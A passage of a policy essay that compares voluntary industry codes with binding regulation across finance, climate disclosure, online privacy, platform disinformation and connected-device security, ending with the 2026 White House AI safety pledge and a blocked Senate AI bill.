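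In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary programme called Consolidated Supervised Entities. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a bank that joined let the SEC supervise its entire group, including companies that had been outside the agency's reach. In return, its broker-dealer, the part that trades securities, could calculate its capital with mathematical models, a more favourable method than the SEC's standard formula.

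The group also had to keep capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, and enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a year without new unsecured loans. It had to report regularly and let inspectors examine its books. The SEC directly supervised five banks under the programme: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

The banks accepted supervision that no American law required of them, but they also benefited by gaining easier capital rules and access to Europe. The new capital standards were based on firms' own models, much as the industry had proposed in 1994. But the SEC may have been following bank regulators, who had adopted such models in the meantime.

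Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008. Rumours spread that it was short of cash, lenders withdrew within days, and on 16 March JP Morgan agreed to buy it with support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. According to its own data, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital requirements throughout.

Bear Stearns could meet the 10% capital requirement while deeply in debt because the requirement applied to assets weighted by risk. Its total assets were about 33 times its capital. A hypothetical bank with assets of 330 and capital of 10 would have the same ratio. If the rules count each asset at a quarter of its value on average, the bank's risk-weighted assets are 82.5 and its capital ratio is about 12%, above the minimum. But a fall of just over 3% in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital.

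The programme set no separate limit on leverage, the ratio of assets to capital. The earlier rules had not limited the whole group's leverage either, because they covered only the broker-dealer, which could choose a different test.

The liquidity requirement had a similar gap. The SEC assumed that a bank in trouble might lose its unsecured loans but could still borrow against good collateral. Bear Stearns held $21 billion in liquid assets in early March, up from $7.6 billion the previous May. That was still not enough when lenders refused to lend even against safe collateral. The SEC said that no regulatory model in use at commercial or investment banks had allowed for this.

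The SEC Office of Inspector General also criticised how the agency ran the programme. Staff knew before Bear Stearns joined that its holdings of mortgage securities exceeded its own internal limits, but did not try to reduce them. They also knew its risk managers were understaffed and at times lacked expertise in mortgages. They let the banks' internal auditors do work that the rule assigned to outside auditors. The SEC admitted four of the five banks before its inspectors had finished their work. The economist Albert Kyle, whom the inspector general hired for the audit, concluded that staff acted as if they had no mandate to demand more capital while the ratio stayed above 10%. The inspector general did not try to establish why Bear Stearns collapsed, and found no specific evidence that these failings contributed.

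SEC chairman Christopher Cox announced the end of the programme on 26 September 2008. In the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he said that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that banks' freedom to withdraw whenever they liked had weakened the SEC's mandate.

Cox's explanation is only partly convincing. A bank that withdrew would have faced the European restrictions again, so banks had a strong reason to stay. The SEC's staff also had information that they did not act on, although a regulator without clear legal authority may well hesitate to press a bank. Compulsory supervision did not guarantee safety either, since Citigroup, which the Federal Reserve supervised, needed a government rescue that November. In any case, the SEC had almost no banks left to supervise, because Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale,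 and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to the Federal Reserve's supervision.

### Climate disclosure

In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Its members came mainly from banks, insurers, investors and other companies. In 2017 they recommended that companies tell investors four things about climate risk: who is responsible for it (governance), how climate change could affect the business (strategy), what procedures the company has for handling the risk (risk management), and figures such as emissions (metrics and targets).

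Investors learn the most about a company's exposure from the last two categories, which are also where the company has the most to lose by being specific. More than 2,000 companies and associations endorsed the recommendations within a few years, but a company could endorse them without following all of them.

In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold tested whether endorsement changed what companies disclosed. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to categorise sentences about climate risk, using more than 17,000 hand-labelled examples. They then applied it to six years of annual reports from more than 800 supporters, including reports from before 2017.

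The share of the reports containing such information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Companies disclosed particularly little about strategy or metrics and targets, except in energy and utilities. Bingler and colleagues suspect that many supporters simply rearranged information they already published.

The task force's own figures looked better. It estimated an increase of 6 percentage points, but it counted whether a company disclosed something in a category, not how much, and it included companies that had not endorsed the recommendations. In the strategy category, a later count found that 61% of companies described climate-related risks and opportunities in 2021, up from 42% in 2019, according to ESG Today's *TCFD Update Finds More Companies Providing Climate-Related Disclosure, Driven by Investor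 Demand*. In a yes-or-no count, a short general passage can score the same as a detailed analysis.

*The Impact of TCFD Reporting*, by Auzepy, Tönjes and Funk, is more favourable. It examined 3,335 reports from 188 banks and found that the banks disclosed more after declaring their support for the TCFD. The study covered about 18 reports per bank, while Bingler and colleagues looked only at annual reports and would have missed anything a company published elsewhere. But *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), a survey of this research, notes that the banks' disclosures also varied greatly between categories.

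Companies can disclose more without being more informative. In *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives, Corporate Emissions*, Leippold, Bingler and colleagues (2022) used a similar model to look for vague climate claims in 14,584 annual reports from large companies around the world. Initiatives in which investors press particular companies reduced such claims, but companies could still make them under voluntary disclosure frameworks. Companies with more negative news coverage also made more of these claims, which suggests that some were trying to repair their image.

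The French case suggests that a legal duty can increase disclosure. From 2016, France required large financial institutions to report on climate risk in detail, and it was the only country with such a rule during the years that Bingler and colleagues studied. By 2020, the French companies in their sample disclosed much more than the rest, especially on strategy and on metrics and targets, the categories that voluntary supporters elsewhere tended to neglect. However, this is only one country, and French companies may have differed in other ways.

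Other governments then built the recommendations into their own rules. New Zealand passed a law in 2021, Britain made similar reporting compulsory for its largest companies from April 2022, and Switzerland followed in 2024. The International Sustainability Standards Board, whose standards countries can adopt as law, kept the four categories in its 2023 climate standard and added requirements such as industry-specific figures. In the United States, the SEC adopted a related rule in March 2024, but suspended it a month later because of lawsuits and stopped defending it in 2025.

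### Threats and borrowed rules

The strength of the threat helps explain how much the firms promised. In 1995, when Congress was unlikely to act and the SEC was not asking it to, the derivatives dealers offered to provide reports but not to accept a capital requirement. Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model predicts a small promise when a law is unlikely. The European directive, by contrast, was already law, and the investment banks accepted supervision of their entire groups. But they could satisfy the directive by having a supervisor, so it gave them no reason to want a demanding one.

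With climate disclosure, the threat of regulation grew slowly and differed between countries. Until 2020, most supporters faced only the possibility of a law, and the study of annual reports suggests they did not change much. They had little reason to do more, because endorsement required almost nothing of them and no government had offered to drop its plans in return for fuller disclosure.

The later rules also differed in what they borrowed from the voluntary frameworks. The climate rules adopted the task force's categories, but governments could still make the neglected ones compulsory or add to them. The 2000 law took nothing from the derivatives dealers' framework. The SEC's 2004 programme used the kind of capital model that dealers had proposed ten years earlier, but took its minimum ratio and risk weights from international banking standards. Legislators who copy a voluntary code's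 list of topics can still demand more under each one. If they also let a company measure its risk with its own model, the company helps decide how much the law requires of it.

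## What happened in internet governance?

The threat of a law receded for American internet companies, whereas in most of the environmental and financial cases it grew or stayed vague. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Congress for an online privacy law in 2000 and dropped the request in 2001, after companies had set up several codes to prevent such a law. In Europe, large platforms signed a detailed code on disinformation in 2022 and cut their commitments in 2025, shortly before auditors were due to check them. In Britain, the government wrote a voluntary code for connected devices and later turned part of it into law.

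### American privacy codes under threat

The FTC had little power to write privacy rules itself, so its main threat was to recommend a law to Congress. In 1998 it found that 92% of commercial websites in a random sample collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about how they handled it. It asked for a law to protect children, which Congress passed that year. It gave companies more time to regulate themselves on everything else.

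Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, traced five industry programmes from this period.

- Individual Reference Services Group, 1997. Fourteen companies that sold information for identifying or finding people, including the three big credit bureaus, agreed to limit sales of non-public data.
- Online Privacy Alliance, 1998. More than 60 companies and associations backed guidelines for privacy policies.
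- BBBOnline Privacy Program, 1998. The Better Business Bureaus, which handle consumer complaints, awarded a seal to websites that accepted verification and a procedure for settling disputes.
- Network Advertising Initiative (NAI), 1999. Companies that tracked people across many websites to choose advertisements for them announced the group at an FTC workshop.
- Privacy Leadership Initiative, June 2000. IBM, Ford, AT&T and others later announced a campaign costing $30 million to $40 million to show consumers how to protect their own privacy.

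More websites also began to post privacy disclosures. According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Privacy Online* (2000), the share with at least one rose from 14% in 1998 to 66% in 1999 and 88% in 2000. Part of this increase arose because the two later samples came from busier websites, but the share also rose among the most popular sites, from 71% to 100%.

Even a note that an order form was secure counted as a disclosure, so the FTC also checked for four things: notice of what the site did with data, a choice about further uses, access to one's own data, and security. In 2000, only 20% of the randomly chosen sites that collected personal data offered all four at least in part, up from 10% in a similar survey a year earlier. Only 8% of the random sample displayed a privacy seal. Companies had quickly posted disclosures, the most visible step, but had moved more slowly on the other measures.

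In May 2000 the FTC voted three to two to ask Congress for a law. The NAI published its principles two months later. Its members promised to tell people about tracking, let them opt out, and not use sensitive medical or financial data that identified a person. They also promised to submit to an outside enforcement programme or, if none was available within six months, publish independent audits.

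The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) praised the NAI's principles but still asked for a law. *Online Profiling* (2000) acknowledged that NAI members accounted for over 90% of the industry by revenue and advertisements served, but argued that a voluntary code couldn't bind other companies or stop members from leaving. The FTC also thought the principles would probably qualify as a safe harbour, meaning that companies that followed them would satisfy the law. So although the NAI had failed to stop the FTC from asking for a law, it had a good chance of supplying the rules companies would follow under it.

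One dissenting commissioner, Orson Swindle, feared that asking for a law anyway would discourage companies from regulating themselves. If he was right, the codes might have collapsed because companies had gained nothing by behaving well. The NAI listed slightly more members in November 2000 than a year earlier, so its membership shows no sign of this in the first few months.

### After the FTC stopped asking for a law

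Timothy Muris became FTC chairman in June 2001. On 4 October he said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation", according to the Federal Trade Commission (2001). He promised instead to increase the agency's privacy resources by 50% and to enforce existing laws, including against companies that broke their own privacy promises. Critics replied that without a new law, companies that had already adopted fair practices would be at a disadvantage, as reported in Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*. The threat of legislation did not disappear entirely, since the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Privacy* (2002) was still tracking privacy bills in November 2002, but the bills had lost the main regulator's support.

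Most of the programmes faded at about this time. The Individual Reference Services Group closed in September 2001. The Online Privacy Alliance reported no substantial activity after that year, although its website stayed up. The Privacy Leadership Initiative still claimed credit for better practices in March 2002 (Privacy Leadership Initiative, 2002), but by July it had handed its work to other groups. BBBOnline, the most demanding of the five, lasted until 2007.

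Gellman and Dixon conclude that companies kept these programmes going only while they feared regulation. The Individual Reference Services Group said it closed because a 1999 financial privacy law now regulated its information. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive, saying that the law didn't cover the group's members. Their judgement seems too harsh. The law left out much of what the members sold, such as public records, but it did reach an important part of their business. In April 2001 a federal court had ruled, in a case the group helped bring, that rules under the law restricted the sale of personal details from credit bureaus' files.

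The World Privacy Forum (2007), a consumer research group, reconstructed the NAI's membership from archived web pages and found 12 members in November 2000, five in 2001, and two in both 2002 and 2003.

The industry's code lost members as soon as the threat of regulation receded, but mergers and business failures explain much of the fall between 2000 and 2001. The internet advertising market collapsed in the same period. One of the 12 members was a division of another, DoubleClick, and five belonged to a single holding company, CMGI, which was closing its advertising businesses in 2001.

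The following year is more revealing, because two companies that were still in business stayed in the group but gave up its obligations. 24/7 and L90 were full members in November 2001, and a year later they appeared as associate members, a new category that didn't have to follow the principles. This is what one would expect if the code had become less useful to them. However, 24/7 was a full member again by November 2004, three years before the FTC returned to the subject, so the threat of regulation can't have been its only reason for belonging.

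Oversight weakened too. The NAI had assigned enforcement to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. In 2002, TRUSTe published how many complaints it received about the NAI and what they concerned. From 2003 it reported only the complaints it had resolved, from 2005 it reported only a total, and from September 2006 it reported nothing. In 2005, TRUSTe was also an associate member of the group it was supposed to oversee. The World Privacy Forum found no public evidence that anyone had carried out the promised audits.

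The NAI became active again when the FTC renewed its interest in targeted advertising. Several companies joined or said they would in 2007, as the FTC prepared a public meeting on the subject. The group then began to reassess its seven-year-old principles. ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules* attributes this partly to guidelines the FTC had proposed and partly to changes in technology. The old principles dealt with ordinary cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, but advertisers could now also track people by other means.

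### What survived on the websites

The available evidence suggests that companies became better at protecting privacy. They should have become worse if they had cared only about the threat of regulation. In December 2001 the accounting firm Ernst & Young repeated the FTC's survey for the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a Washington think tank. *Web Survey Finds Decline in Collection of Private Information* (International Information Programs, 2002) reports the main results.

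Of the randomly chosen sites, 83% had some privacy disclosure, down slightly from 88% in 2000. But the share that collected personal details beyond an email address had fallen from 87% to 74%, and the share that let outside companies place cookies from 57% to 25%. Among the most popular sites, the share that let people choose whether the site passed on their data rose from 77% to 93%.

The think tank opposed new privacy laws (News On 6, *Survey says Internet sites collecting less personal data from Web surfers*, 2002), but it used the FTC's own method and hired an outside firm. A bigger problem is that the survey took place only two months after Muris's speech, too soon for most companies to have dismantled anything. The advertising slump could also explain much of the fall in outside cookies, since fewer advertising networks were left to place them. Later surveys would not settle the matter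 either, because from 2004 a California law required commercial websites to post privacy policies.

Still, companies had more reason to leave their joint programmes than to remove the privacy policies from their own websites. A privacy policy costs little to keep, and removing it might attract attention. A joint programme requires fees, staff and audits every year, and members can save that money by leaving. Withdrawing the threat of regulation therefore did the most damage to the bodies that were supposed to check whether companies kept their promises.

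The Safe Harbor agreement between the United States and the European Union is a useful comparison because the law behind it remained in force. European law restricted exports of personal data, and from 2000 American companies could receive such data if they certified each year that they followed certain privacy principles. This lasting legal incentive kept companies in the programme, which outlived most of the purely private ones, but it did not make them comply. Gellman and Dixon cite three studies, from 2001, 2004 and 2008, in which many participants did not meet the requirements. The US Commerce Department, which ran the programme, did not audit them.

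### Europe's code on disinformation

In April 2018 the European Commission asked online platforms to write a code against disinformation and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were poor. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed a code that autumn. They promised, for example, to stop advertising revenue from going to sites that spread disinformation and to label political advertisements, but each company chose which commitments applied to it. An advisory group of media organisations, fact-checkers and academics complained that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement.

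The second version, published in June 2022, was much more demanding. It contained 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, many of which required platforms to report figures. By then, EU negotiators had agreed on the Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to society, including disinformation, and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The companies wrote the 2022 code with this law in mind, and its preamble states the aim of making it a code of conduct under the Act. Following such a code is voluntary but counts as one way to reduce risk. A platform that signed could hope to influence how officials would interpret a broad legal duty, and no auditor would yet check its commitments under the code.

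Platforms often didn't do what they had agreed to do. Academics who examined the first reports from Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter found that 55% of the answers about what the companies were doing were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Twitter, now X, left the code in 2023.

The remaining signatories asked for the code to become a formal code of conduct. The European Commission and a board of national regulators approved the change on 13 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 July. From then on, independent auditors would check every year whether the largest platforms kept their commitments. If they found failings, the platform would have one month to respond to their recommendations.

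### What the platforms dropped

On 22 January 2025, three weeks before the endorsement, the Commission published new lists of what each platform was willing to sign. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that is itself a signatory, compared them with the 2022 lists. Its *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) covers 11 services, such as YouTube and LinkedIn, and counts a measure once for each service that signed up to it.

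| Part of the code | Sign-ups in 2022 | Sign-ups in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work with fact-checkers | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Keeping advertising money from disinformation | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Tools for users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Action against fake accounts and manipulation | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Running the code and reporting on it | 365 | 313 | −14% |
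| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The group's later brief, *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, gives slightly different totals for a few services but the same overall fall of 31%. That figure understates the change, because sign-ups fell by 44% when the measures for running the code and reporting on it are excluded. By 2025 these administrative measures made up more than half of the platforms' remaining commitments.

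The companies gave different reasons.

- Google withdrew Search and YouTube from all fact-checking measures. It said these were not a "relevant, pertinent and practicable" way to reduce disinformation there, and that users had other ways to check facts, which it did not name.
- Microsoft's LinkedIn said fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks. It also cited "auditing challenges" and objected that terms such as "media literacy" were too vague.
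- TikTok and Google's advertising service dropped all 24 political advertising measures each, on the ground that they don't allow such advertisements.
- TikTok kept some fact-checking measures on condition that similar services did the same.
- Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking measures for Facebook and Instagram but said it would keep them under review. Two weeks earlier, it had announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States.

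Some of these reasons are better than others. Google decided to stop accepting political advertisements in the EU because of a separate law due to apply from October 2025, so it had less need for rules about them. TikTok had banned political advertisements in 2019, three years before it signed the 24 measures, so the ban doesn't explain why it changed its mind. In its 2024 risk assessment, LinkedIn rated the risk from election misinformation as high and stated that it already worked with outside fact-checkers.

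LinkedIn could continue that work without promising it, just as some AI companies now keep practices that go beyond the law in a separate document. LinkedIn's complaint about audits is the most direct evidence that the new legal status affected what companies signed. Democracy Reporting International finds the complaint weak, because the code's measures are more precise than the Act's general duties and should be easier to audit. But precision can worry a company, because an auditor can prove a missed target more easily than a breach of a general duty.

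All the platforms that had promised to help set up an independent body to vet researchers withdrew from that commitment. They had a reasonable case here, because the Act gives national regulators the job of vetting researchers who want access to platforms' data. Dropping part of a voluntary code doesn't necessarily weaken protection when a law takes over that part.

American politics may also have contributed. Donald Trump returned to office two days before the Commission published the new lists, and his allies attacked fact-checking as censorship. But if politics were the main reason, Meta should have made some of the deepest cuts, since it had publicly turned against fact-checking in the United States. Facebook reduced its sign-ups by 14%, while LinkedIn and Microsoft's other two services cut theirs by more than half. The companies faced the same law and political climate, so their own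 circumstances must account for much of the difference.

How much users lost is uncertain, because some of the abandoned promises had never had much effect. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), by a network of European fact-checkers, accuses some platforms of formally giving up commitments they had ignored for years. In *Accountability in name only* (2026), a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, respondents had little idea how their work influenced platforms' decisions. Fact-checkers often depend on platforms for money, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the academics' review of the first reports also found large gaps. The 2022 code was thus stricter than what platforms actually did, and the prospect of audits narrowed the difference by leading platforms to commit to less.

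Platforms that withdraw from part of the code must still reduce the risks of disinformation by law, and the Commission can ask them to show that their own measures work as well as the code's. The cuts are therefore better understood as a choice to remain under the general duty without the specific commitments. This differs from the ratchet effect, because officials already knew what the platforms had promised.

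### Britain's code for connected devices

In 2016 criminals used malicious software called Mirai to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. They used the devices to flood other computers with traffic, which made several major websites unreachable. The owners often noticed nothing, so manufacturers had little commercial reason to fix the problem.

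The British government published a voluntary code for makers of internet-connected devices in October 2018. Its 13 guidelines included banning default passwords, encrypting data and making it easy for people to delete personal information. Earlier that year, ministers had said they would prefer the market to solve the problem, but would make the guidelines compulsory if it didn't do so quickly. HP and Centrica Hive, which makes smart heating controls, were the first companies to commit to the code.

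Most others were slow to act. The second guideline was to give the public a way to report security flaws. Researchers for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, checked each year whether more than 300 makers of connected devices worldwide did this. Under 10% did in 2018, and about 27% did in 2022. The share rose steadily as the law came closer, but most of the companies still had not taken this cheap and well-understood step. Many of them may have sold little in Britain and had no reason to follow its politics.

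In January 2020 the government announced that it would legislate. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its rules for devices took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover products such as phones, televisions, speakers and toys. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Three of the 13 guidelines became binding, though not in full.

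| Guideline in the 2018 code | What the law requires | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No default passwords | Each device must have its own password, or the user must set one | Little |
| A way to report security flaws | The maker must publish a contact and say when people will get a reply | A duty to fix the flaws |
| Keep software updated | The maker must publish how long it will provide security updates | A minimum period, or a duty to make every device updatable |

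The government had ranked the guidelines by importance in 2018 and told manufacturers to start with these three because they would bring the largest short-term security benefits. They are also fairly easy to turn into one rule for every product. An inspector can check whether two cameras have the same password or whether a company has published an end date for updates. It is much harder to write a general rule for how far a toy and a television should each "minimise exposed attack surfaces", which is another of the guidelines.

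The government made the rules easy to check, but this also made two of them less demanding. A manufacturer can comply by promising updates for six months or for ten years, as long as it publishes the period. The duty to publish may encourage longer support, but only if buyers compare the periods.

The influence of threatened British law is also hard to separate from that of laws elsewhere. A Californian law has required reasonable security features, such as a unique password for each device, since January 2020, and many manufacturers sell the same product in Britain and California. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 went beyond Britain's short list of basic measures. Its main duties apply from December 2027 and will require manufacturers to handle security flaws and generally to support products for at least five years.

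### How timing affected the promises

The European code shows that voluntary commitments can shrink once a law takes effect. In 2018, when regulation was only a possibility, the platforms signed general commitments. In 2022, when the law was nearly finished, they signed detailed ones. In early 2025, with the law in force, they signed fewer. The important change between 2022 and 2025 was that auditors would now check whether platforms kept their commitments. Before that, a platform could gain influence and goodwill by signing a demanding code, and risk little if it fell short.

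The pollution models don't include this last step, because firms in them mostly can't take back a promise. A firm that can take back its promises may promise the most when a law is close enough to be worth influencing but no one can yet enforce them. British device makers couldn't do this, because the government had written the code and a manufacturer could not remove a guideline by withdrawing its support.

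The American case suggests that the threat of regulation must also last. Companies set up their privacy programmes within about three years and let most of them lapse almost as quickly, but the advertising crash makes it impossible to tell how many would have survived without it. Programmes that depended on annual fees and outside checks were the most vulnerable. An AI company that stopped expecting a law might likewise leave its safety framework online for years while cutting the staff and outside testing needed to implement it, and readers could not detect the change from the text alone.

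## Do voluntary codes keep laws from being passed?

According to the campaign models, companies can prevent a law by doing enough voluntarily that nobody thinks a law is worth fighting for. This works only if people want a law less once companies have acted. Researchers have tested that assumption on voters, activists and officials, with conflicting results. In a later, real case involving AI, six companies signed a safety pledge at the White House on 29 September 2026, and a senator blocked a safety bill the same day.

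### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, surveyed three groups whose demands can lead to environmental laws: voters, activists reached with help from the bird conservation group Audubon, and government officials in a pilot for the CivicPulse survey panel. They tested how each group responded when companies set up a voluntary environmental programme, and whether the response depended on the whole industry joining. One topic was neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, for which the possible laws included a complete ban.

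Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company took part. Malhotra told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may use such programmes to signal that they are already solving the problem, so that burdensome rules look unnecessary. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, infers that the cheapest way for an industry to shield itself from regulation is a shallow commitment that all its companies join. If this holds for AI, a weak pledge that every developer signs could do more to stop a law than one developer's strict framework.

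Later experiments found much smaller effects on the public. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans, using promises that real companies had made. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste. Some were also told that the company supported or opposed a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. The pledges improved people's opinion of Coca-Cola but had no significant effect on support for the law, and they did not make the company more persuasive when it took a side.

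In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoid insecticides because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. They described Walmart's efforts to limit the insecticides, added praise from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and gave all participants arguments against regulation so they would feel free to oppose it. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

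This small change seems to reflect two opposite reactions. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose a law, which was associated with more support. An AI company's framework could have both effects, since it shows that the company is working on a risk and that a rule would be feasible.

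Walmart is only one company, and Malhotra and colleagues had found the strongest effect when a whole industry acted, so Kim and colleagues also repeated the industry-wide part of the earlier study. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result. The repeat compared each person's own answers, which could hide a change if people like to seem consistent. In the Walmart test, however, this kind of comparison showed a larger effect (5 points) than comparing separate groups did (3 points).

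Other studies also give little sign that voluntary action reduces public support for a law.

- Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announce a change in their practices, public support for a law requiring it can rise. The effect depended on people's political orientation.
- *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law. People who got the chance to invest in a climate-friendly fund were no less willing to vote for the law or to donate to political causes that supported climate regulation. This concerns people's own good deeds, not those of companies, but it measured donations as well as opinions.

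Public opinion also seems to do little to stop companies from making empty promises. Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens in late 2019 about plastic packaging and car emissions. Some read about an industry's voluntary measures, and others read the same text followed by an accusation of greenwashing. The accusation lowered people's faith in the measures but hardly changed their support for a law. Kolcava suggests that many people already had firm views on these subjects, and concludes that organised campaigns restrain companies more effectively than broad shifts in opinion.

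The later studies tested ordinary people, so they don't show whether a voluntary code can discourage activists or officials, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Activists and officials matter more than the public in the campaign models, where a law depends on whether an organised group decides to fight for it. Malhotra and colleagues found an effect on both groups, but nobody knows whether members of Congress, who hear from lobbyists on both sides every week, would react like the officials surveyed.

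### Public opinion on AI rules

Most people already prefer binding AI rules to voluntary ones. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to judge combinations of policies, which shows how much each feature matters to them. Respondents generally preferred public oversight to company self-regulation, and safety to innovation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), an American poll from June 2026, found that 65% of voters wanted to require the government to review the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. The institute favours stronger AI safety rules and wrote the questions, but the margin is wide.

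Neither survey tested whether learning about a company's pledge changes people's minds. Even if a pledge lowered support for mandatory review by 5 points, the size of the largest shift in the Walmart experiment, a clear majority would still support it. Weak public demand therefore can't be the main reason Congress has not passed a law, and a pledge that keeps a law from passing would have to do so mainly by giving politicians a reason not to act.

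### The White House pledge of September 2026

President Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, after a series of AI security incidents. OpenAI faces a lawsuit over one of them, a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI then signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

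The companies made four promises, and in early December they agreed on deadlines for them with the White House's AI task force. LaCasse sets out the deadlines in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

| Promise | What the company has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Give staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking or entering systems they shouldn't | 31 December 2026 |
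| Outside evaluation | Arrange for a third party to assess the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended | 31 January 2027 |
| Independent committee | Have a committee at board level review reports on the controls | 31 January 2027 |

All four promises concern how a company organises its oversight. None sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, unlike the capability thresholds in the companies' own frameworks. Some of the promises require little change. OpenAI, for example, already had a safety panel and a board committee that oversaw its decisions. The outside evaluation could be more demanding, depending on what evaluators may see and whether a company has to act on their findings.

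The White House announced no penalty for breaking the promises, and LaCasse reports that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission. The commission could still bring a deception case against a signatory that broke its promises, though it would have to show that consumers had been misled.

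The pledge also covers only part of the industry. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but Amazon is not among the six signatories Duball lists. If Malhotra and colleagues are right that a code deflects regulation best when every company joins, partial coverage makes the pledge less useful for that purpose.

### The Senate bill that failed on the same day

Earlier that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would have created a safety board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to adopt safety plans and report incidents, within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

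Warner tried to pass the AI safety bill by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate never voted, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported the bill.

The evidence that the companies' pledge killed the bill is poor. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons for objecting, and the pledge is not among them. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, that he would prefer a role for independent judges, and that a federal standard must also deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. He warned against legislating in haste and said he was working on his own bill on catastrophic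 risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. The pledge, which concerned frontier safety teams, is also unlikely to explain why he blocked an unrelated Republican bill the next day that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, as reported in Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The Senate was also stuck before the companies signed anything. More than two weeks earlier, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators disagreed about how far a law should go. On 15 September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found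 no consensus that day, and Trump still opposed regulation. Early on 29 September, before the White House released the pledge, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, came closest to linking the pledge with the lack of a law. After the White House meeting, he praised the industry's statement of principles and its "robust internal controls" but did not commit to any legislation. He also gave other reasons for waiting, saying that technical progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus was hard to find.

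Johnson's answer suggests that the pledge was useful to politicians who already opposed a law. In Hansen's model, a government can use a voluntary agreement to keep an issue away from a legislature it disagrees with. Trump's position was similar, since he opposed regulation while senators from both parties were drafting bills. He and Johnson could cite the pledge when reporters asked what they were doing about AI. It may therefore have made inaction easier to defend without changing anyone's vote.

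### Replacing a law or preparing for one

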